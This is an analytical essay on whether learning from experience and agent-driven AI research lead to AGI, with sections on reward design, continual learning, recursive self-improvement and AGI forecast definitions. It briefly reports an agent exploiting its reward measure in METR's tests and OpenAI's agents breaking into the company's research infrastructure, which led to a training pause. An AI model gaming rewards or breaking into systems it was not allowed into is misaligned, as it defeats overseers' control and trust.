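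In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to the assumption that reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can combine several aims by weighting them. For example, a kitchen robot might gain one point for each clean plate and lose 100 for each broken one. But someone has to choose the weights, and a robot that learned under one weighting may behave badly under another.

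A bigger difficulty is that trial and error might never find the right behaviour. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent would find it, but they don't guarantee how much experience that would take. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 interview, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, recalls a project called Universe that trained an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent hardly ever reached a reward by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

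If a task takes ten correct clicks in a row and the screen always offers 20 places to click, random clicking succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts (20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³). A model that already picks the right place 80% of the time succeeds about once in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Karpathy concludes that developers had to build language models before they could train useful agents.

### How agents learn today

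Current training follows that order. To teach a language model to repair software, a developer might give it a faulty program and let it try eight times, with automatic tests scoring each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below. One common algorithm adjusts the weights in proportion to these differences, which makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

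This is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the model acts and the environment supplies the result. But it normally stops when the company releases the model, and after that the model adapts only to the text in its input. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that this adaptation also counts as learning. Sutton is stricter in the Sequoia Capital podcast, where his main complaint about language models is that their weights never change while they are in use.

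The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated how much information a model stores per token in each kind of learning. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store roughly 0.07 bits per token. In use, the model holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token of input, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the input to working memory. The difference in knowledge is smaller than this ratio, since about 17 bits are enough to record which token appeared. But the estimate fits Karpathy's observation that a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its input.

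### Feedback outside mathematics and code

Silver and Sutton illustrate their third premise with a cake. An expert can read a proposed recipe and rate it, or someone can eat the cake and say whether it was good. If the agent learns from the expert's ratings, it can't discover recipes that the expert would wrongly reject. Silver and Sutton suggest that other agents could also learn from outcomes, such as heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide measurements for a scientific agent.

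However, many results appear late or are hard to trace to one action. The wording of a contract may matter only if the parties have a dispute ten years later, and a single agent's effect on atmospheric carbon dioxide would usually be too small to detect.

Sutton's answer to delay is temporal difference learning, which he explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, another 2025 interview. The agent learns a value function V, which predicts the eventual outcome from the current situation. In its simplest form, after each step it computes

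δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation),

where r is any reward received on the way. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.7, δ is 0.2. That rewards the capture immediately, though the game may last another 40 moves. Sutton says the same method would work for someone building a company over ten years. But a chess program can play millions of games to the end and find out what a captured piece is worth. Nobody can found a million companies to find out the value of an early hire.

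Another question is who chooses the signal. Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjusts that reward according to how satisfied the user is. This brings back human judgement, but of results instead of proposals. The method would also have to cope with agents that exploit the measure, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Silver and Sutton think trial and error can often correct a bad reward, but they don't claim it always will.

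### Whether skill carries over

If good feedback remains concentrated in mathematics and code, the argument depends on skills learned there carrying over to other work. Patel raised with Sutton the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games, was a general method for producing specialists. It had to be trained separately for each game, and skill at one did not carry over to another.

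Sutton replied that MuZero's designers hadn't been aiming for a single agent that could play everything, but said that researchers weren't seeing good transfer anywhere. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data. If several solutions fit, he argued, nothing in the procedure favours the one that will work on new problems. When a network does generalise well, researchers have kept trying designs until they found one that did.

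Patel pointed out that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems, and that coding agents were getting better at design, where many programs would meet the specification. Sutton answered that nobody knows what these models saw in training, and that a problem with only one solution is a poor test of generalisation. The objection about single solutions doesn't apply to Patel's coding example, but the one about training data does.

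Sutton's claim looks too strong after GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of unpublished games on ARC-AGI-3. METR also found that the length of tasks models can complete is growing in several fields besides software. Neither result isolates the effect of agent training, because companies make other improvements to their models at the same time. Every model scored zero in law in SemiAnalysis's tests of realistic work, despite years of progress in programming.

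A direct test would be to train a model further on programming and see whether it improved at unrelated work. A second copy, trained on more text with the same computing power, would serve as a control to show whether any gain came from agent training. Neither Patel nor Sutton cited such an experiment, and *Welcome to the Era of Experience* reports no experiments of its own. The evidence for this step is thin, though the whole argument depends on it.

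### Learning that lasts

New employees become useful partly by learning what their clients like and how their company works. Sutton explains the need for such learning with what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Nobody can teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn about its own part of the world when it gets there.

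One of the podcast hosts suggested keeping common skills in the weights and personal details in the input. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the input but says the weights must also be able to change. His example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A system with fixed weights might be unable to replace such a basic skill.

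Some products already update their models' weights from use. Javed mentions the programming tool Cursor, whose autocomplete model learns from batches of data collected from many users. But a batch update changes the model in the same way for everyone, so one user can't use it to teach a private copy something specific. Updating on one example at a time tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old knowledge.

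A model with only two weights shows how learning a new answer can spoil an old one. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has set w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. For the old input (1, 0), it correctly predicts 1. For a new input (1, 1), the right answer is 3, but the model predicts 1, an error of 2. An ordinary update divides the correction equally between the weights, giving w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model now answers the new input correctly, but its answer to the old one has changed from 1 to 2. If w₁ had stayed at 1 and w₂ had risen to 2, both answers would have been right.

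Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and the first part of his cure works like this example. Each weight gets its own step size, which controls how much an update changes it, and the system learns which weights to protect. The second part, an algorithm called continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights so that the network doesn't run out of fresh ones to learn with. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's larger design, in which every component learns continually and the agent keeps creating its own abstractions.

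Sutton and Javed haven't yet shown that this works in a system as capable as a current language model. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than add the method to an existing one. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. They also have a company to promote. But other researchers are making a similar bet. Fortune (2026) reports that Adaption Labs and Core Automation are pursuing continual learning, and that Silver has left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence.

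### Models of the world

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes that language models lack the world models needed for planning. A world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a certain action. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast. Suppose its model predicts a 30% chance that the user will go to the gym, lowering her resting heart rate by five beats a minute, and a 60% chance that she will follow the podcast, lowering it by two. The expected reduction is 1.5 beats for the gym and 1.2 for the podcast, so the assistant recommends the gym. If it later learns that she goes only 10% of the time, the gym's expected reduction falls to 0.5 beats and the podcast becomes the better choice.

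Sutton objects that language models predict what a person would say, not what the world will do. Patel replied that anyone can ask a model what will happen next and get a prediction. Sutton said this didn't count, because the model wouldn't change if the prediction were wrong. The weights wouldn't change, but a model can revise its approach after reading a result. Astra even modeled a small world in order to plan, by writing a program that predicted the guards' patrols in a maze game. This doesn't show that Astra could do the same in a hospital or a factory, where the rules are less clear-cut.

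On the podcast, Sutton also said that AI has no examples of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he expected that someone might find a counterexample. His paper with Silver cites one, MuZero, which planned with a model it had learned. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovers for itself. For example, someone planning a journey thinks about flights and cities without predicting each movement of her legs.

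### Whether to start with a language model

Sutton accepts that AGI needs experience but thinks language models are the wrong place to begin. In his view, a system is intelligent only if it can achieve goals, and predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argues, no output is right or wrong, so the model's supposed knowledge can't be checked. Patel replied that reinforcement learning adds a goal afterwards, such as solving a mathematics problem. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but said that a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observation.

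Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he observed that methods which scale with computing power keep overtaking methods that build in human knowledge. AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning without human games. But Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle. AlphaProof, the main example in his paper with Silver, started from human proofs.

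Sutton also points out that animals such as squirrels learn a great deal without school. Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. He has also estimated that language makes up 20 to 25% of intelligence, without explaining how he arrived at the figure.

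Karpathy thinks the comparison with animals is misleading. A zebra can run minutes after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Evolution built the ability in, and developers can't rerun evolution, so he regards training on text as a crude substitute. Patel objected that three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain, which suggests that evolution supplies a way of learning more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that training on text gives a model both facts and general methods, including the ability to learn from its input. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the methods.

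Karpathy also said in October 2025 that agents would need about a decade before they could work like employees, because they lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers well enough and had no continual learning. He based the estimate on intuition from about 15 years in the field. Three months later, according to The Decoder, he was programming mostly by giving agents instructions in English, though he still complained that they built on wrong assumptions without checking them. Agents have become much better at using computers since then, as Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 shows, but his point about continual learning has held up better.

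Sutton has become more pessimistic about existing methods, or at least more outspoken. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that existing technology was already a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asking for fundamentally new ideas.

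### Which version of the claim survives

AGI does need experience, but some of it can be other people's. Someone has to run an experiment before its result can be written down, but a person can do that and report the result. Human writing already records a great deal of other people's experience. A system needs experience of its own mainly where the facts are local and keep changing, as they do in a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues make lasting memory a condition of AGI, and the Charter's standard would be hard to meet without it. A definition based on answering a fixed set of questions would not require lasting memory.

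The claim that today's agent training supplies this experience is much weaker. Training gives models a lot of practice on tasks that software can check, but it usually ends when the agent starts work. Defenders of the claim would have to show that this practice improves unrelated skills and that agents can keep learning in use. Learning in use might not require changes to the model's weights. If an agent's own notes made it as good at a job after six months as a person with six months' experience there, it would have learned the job in the sense that matters to an employer.

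## Agents that do AI research

If today's methods can't produce AGI, researchers will need better ones, and agents could help find them. Progress on agents would then help bring about AGI even if the agents themselves were narrow, just as a DNA sequencer speeds up biology research although it performs only one task. The argument has four premises.

1. Agents can do a large share of the work of AI research.
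2. Their share of the work makes the research faster.
3. The steps that still need people don't cancel the gain.
4. The research leads to general ability.

When the improved models speed up the next round of research, people in the industry call it recursive self-improvement, or RSI. OpenAI published two pieces about RSI on one day in September 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison joked, "I think it's their new AGI" (Willison, 2026). Like AGI, RSI has several definitions. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly all technologies, while others reserve it for a technology that improves itself without people.

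### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the model does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

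Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. The models may have overrated their own contribution. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the growth since February, so the growth is the more reliable finding. Outside evaluators might be able to check the ratings, because Anthropic plans to give them nearly the same access as its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

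OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself set this goal, took the measurements and declared success. Over the preceding six months, its agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

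By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were also using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An eight-hour attempt adds the same amount to the total whether it succeeds or fails. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

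Both companies measured work inside their own projects, where people chose the questions and could step in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions. They took the central question of an unpublished paper, had an agent spend six days on it, and asked the paper's authors to review the result as a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem. Anonymous peer review is a weaker test because it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

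One of the two questions was whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 of model usage, credits for graphics processors and access to the web. It surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

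The agents failed mainly in their judgment. On the detection question, the agent ruled out all six of its ideas within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been seeking could not exist, which the reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". On the personality question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A second copy of the model reviewed the drafts 15 times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats when they should have started again. Both runs left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the detection question in OpenAI's own harness, though it spent its budget in just over two days.

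Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No human researcher attempted the questions with the same six days and budget, so the test doesn't show how far the agents were behind people. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the engineering results surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Agents can evidently do much of the engineering in AI research, but there is little evidence that they can manage a project whose direction is uncertain.

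### Whether research gets faster

An agent's share of the work is a poor guide to the time it saves. If agents did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% of the original time, making it 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real saving would be smaller because people still have to supervise. Under Amdahl's law, the work that isn't automated limits the speedup, as it did for Gwern's half-automated trading program. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

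Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. That evidence is inconsistent. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but staff estimated their productivity gain at about four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

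Computing power is another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training of models and the rest went to experiments. An agent might write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week, but the experiment still can't run until chips are free. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so agents alone don't explain the record.

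Choosing better experiments would ease this constraint. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers and found that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This seems to conflict with the poor judgment in the six-day projects. One possible explanation is that picking a good next step is easier than recognising that a whole project has failed.

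Agents may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents cut the amount one part uses to a tenth. The total falls from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until agents could improve the other part too.

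These limits reduce the gain from agents, but the evidence does not suggest that they cancel it. The argument also does not require full automation. METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially while people are still involved in it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic does describe such a future, in which people still set the direction but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000.

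### Whether the process could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI could keep accelerating progress in AI even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

- **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. They estimate that efficiency and effort were both tripling each year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
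- **Capability gained from efficiency.** When efficiency doubles, a model gains about 4.5 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. In the logarithmic units of the calculation, this number is 6.5.
- **Research effort gained from capability.** This is the proportion by which one more index point raises effective research effort. Almost no direct measurements exist.

The last number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

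To estimate the actual figure, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain in engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%, because 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. The threshold of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold rise (1.15¹⁶ ≈ 9.4). They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

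They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and human labour is only part of research effort, so the true figure may be well below 9%. However, the figure for the latest models could be higher than the average over 16 points. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, the return to research rises to ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for determining whether the threshold has been passed.

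Agents could bring AGI sooner even if the process never became self-sustaining. If AGI is ten years of research away at the present pace, permanently doubling that pace would cut the wait to five. Companies are still adding staff and chips, and revenue from better models helps pay for more.

People could also slow the process deliberately. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release after its agents broke into its research infrastructure in July 2026. In August, new security rules cut the computing power for one category of training on Astra-class models by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. Restricting one model may therefore slow research overall much less than it slows work on that model.

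### Whether faster research leads to general ability

Past research, done mostly by people, broadened models' abilities, as the rise in the AGI Score from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows. Research that agents accelerate might not have the same effect, because agents help most with tasks whose results a program can check, such as making training faster or raising a benchmark score.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable across the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to create a feedback loop. A model that is good at optimising code finds a better training algorithm, which produces a model that is even better at optimising code, and this cycle can speed up without any improvement in legal work or nursing. Whether broad abilities accelerate too depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them.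 If good training data for legal work ran out, for example, each doubling of efficiency might add less to a model's legal ability than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

Narrow research could still produce a general result. An agent trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep updating their weights during use. This would give them the lasting learning that Sutton considers essential and that current models lack.

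Agents wouldn't have to make such a discovery themselves. If they did the engineering, human researchers would have more time to look for new methods and could test more of them. But the pace of progress would then depend on how quickly people have good ideas, and faster engineering would help less and less. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that agents can't yet take over the search for new methods, though the team concedes that nobody knows how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

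The claim that the research leads to general ability is therefore the weakest of the four premises. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how many agents they run and what tasks the agents do, but those figures don't show whether the resulting models are more general. A better test would be to track the abilities on which models score lowest, such as long-term memory. If these improve faster as agents take on more of the research, the premise will look much stronger. If only programming and mathematical ability improve faster, agents will have accelerated AI research without bringing AGI much closer.

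## How the definition changes the forecast

Two people who agree about how much agents will speed up research can still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they may be predicting different events. The clearest evidence comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. AI Impacts used two different wordings to ask when machines would outperform people at everything.

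- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's probabilities, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so these dates aren't the answers of a typical respondent.

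The 69-year gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. A gap between them appears in every round of the survey.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
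| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figure of 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so they predate most of the agents described above. About 10% of the people it invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample is drawn from.

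### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the question about occupations did not. Respondents also reached the occupations question, but not the tasks question, after considering a series of examples (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and being asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may have led them to give a later date. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

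The survey data are some evidence against the physical-work explanation. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). It seems more likely that respondents misread the question, because a specialist review made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question excluded deployment.

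If the two questions describe nearly the same event, the gap comes more from wording than from a real difference between definitions. The format of the answer matters too. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance after a fixed number of years, such as 20. Respondents who named a year put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those who named a probability implied 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

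### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, avoids some of this confusion by publishing resolution criteria, the written rules that settle whether an event has happened. It has two well-known questions about AGI. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for a single system that can

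- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences that people resolve with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

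Metaculus first counted this milestone as AGI, but later renamed it "weakly general AI" and kept the name "general AI" for a harder question. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the harder question's requirements include a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions and, with suitable robot hardware, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

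Neither Metaculus question requires much agency. A system could pass most of the tests by answering questions, and would have to act only to play the Atari game or build the car. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* shows medians of October 2027 for the weak milestone and July 2032 for the harder one. By late July 2026, the medians were August 2028 and October 2032. The forecast for the weak milestone moved ten months later over a period in which METR's time horizon for the best agents rose from about an hour to at least 16 hours.

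Part of the reason may be that nobody has much to gain from finishing the test. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that models had met every requirement except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited three different models, but under Metaculus's rules one system must meet all four requirements and be able to explain what it is doing. A newer model could probably pass the three written tests alone. But exploring an old video game within a strict limit on practice is worth little to a company, so the forecast depends partly on whether anyone tries.

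The questions can also be settled without anyone watching the system perform. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the harder question, can be settled by a demonstration, by a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. Brockman's remark at Astra's launch would not be enough, because he didn't mention the criteria. But if OpenAI claimed that Astra could assemble the model Ferrari, that might settle the question before anyone outside the company had seen it do so.

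Exact criteria can also miss what people care about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, could meet Metaculus's criteria. This is close to Chollet's objection to measuring skill instead of the ability to acquire it. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but very few took part, and the market's creator will decide the result by whether the winning system feels like AGI.

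### Forecasting what experts will say

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked a panel of experts whether and when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The definition doesn't mention agency, but a system couldn't do most of these jobs without taking actions.

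The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. The date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is later than 2050, because the 2050 median assumes that the agreement comes before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The median expert's conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057, about seven years after the conditional median. This is an approximation, because group medians don't combine exactly.

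A forecast about a vote also depends on how the voters will behave. If a system met the definition in 2040 but 55% of the panel refused to accept it, the forecast event would not have happened. In another part of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported forecasts of this kind as plain probabilities, and it changed the wording after critics objected. Its *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that progress has been rapid, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. The 2026 report also defines AGI inconsistently. The main text uses a 90th percentile standard, but a footnote requires outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

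### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a narrower milestone, the "automated coder," an AI that could take over all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. It would need a lot of agency but little breadth, and the group cares about it mainly because it could speed up AI research.

One way to date the milestone is to decide how long a software task an automated coder would have to complete, and then extend METR's trend to that length. If the current horizon is h, the required one is H and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

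d × log₂(H/h).

If the horizon is 16 hours and a work-year is 2,000 hours, reaching a horizon of one work-year takes about seven doublings (2,000/16 = 125). Reaching three work-years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 8.6 doublings.

| Required horizon | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years | 34 months | 60 months |

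Counting from early 2026, when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, these waits end between the middle of 2028 and early 2031.

Kokotajlo has cut the horizon he requires from three years to one. In this example, the change removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings from the forecast, which shortens the wait by six months if the horizon doubles every four months and by 11 if it doubles every seven. Changing the assumed doubling time from four months to seven adds 21 months to the wait for a one-year horizon and 26 months to the wait for a three-year one. The pace of progress therefore matters more here than the definition. On an exponential trend, even a tenfold disagreement about the threshold amounts to only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate.

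The starting figure is a bigger problem than Kokotajlo's cut, since 16 hours is at the edge of what METR can measure. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, so at the faster rate the two ends of the range are almost 15 months apart. Requiring a higher success rate also pushes the forecast back. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was only about three hours, and going from three hours to 2,000 at four months per doubling takes about 38 months instead of 28. Nobody has timed people on a set of year-long tasks, so METR can't yet use its method to confirm that a model has reached the milestone.

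The next table compares the milestones.

| Milestone | Does it require agency? | Physical work | Breadth | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Yes, because many tasks consist of acting | Yes | Every task | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Yes | Yes | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Only to play one game | No | Four tests | August 2028 |
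| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Only to build a model car | Yes | A few demanding tests | October 2032 |
| Expert agreement (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes, for jobs that involve acting | No | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Yes | No | Programming | 2028 to 2031 in the worked example |

The milestones that cover every task or every job have the latest dates. Requiring agency doesn't seem to make a date late. The automated coder depends on agency more than either Metaculus milestone does, yet in the worked example it arrives before "general AI". The comparison is only suggestive, because different groups of people produced these dates in different years.

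### Definitions or beliefs

Measuring how much people disagree about progress itself requires a fixed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute used one when it asked forecasters to predict when a model would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's procedure leaves little room for argument about what counts, so most of this nine-year range must come from different beliefs about progress. Some of those beliefs look too cautious, because the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began and either doubling rate in the worked example would bring it to eight hours during 2027.

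People given the same definition of AGI can still apply different thresholds. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI for them as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. Some of them presumably disagree about what Astra can do, while others may disagree only about how wide "a wide range" is.

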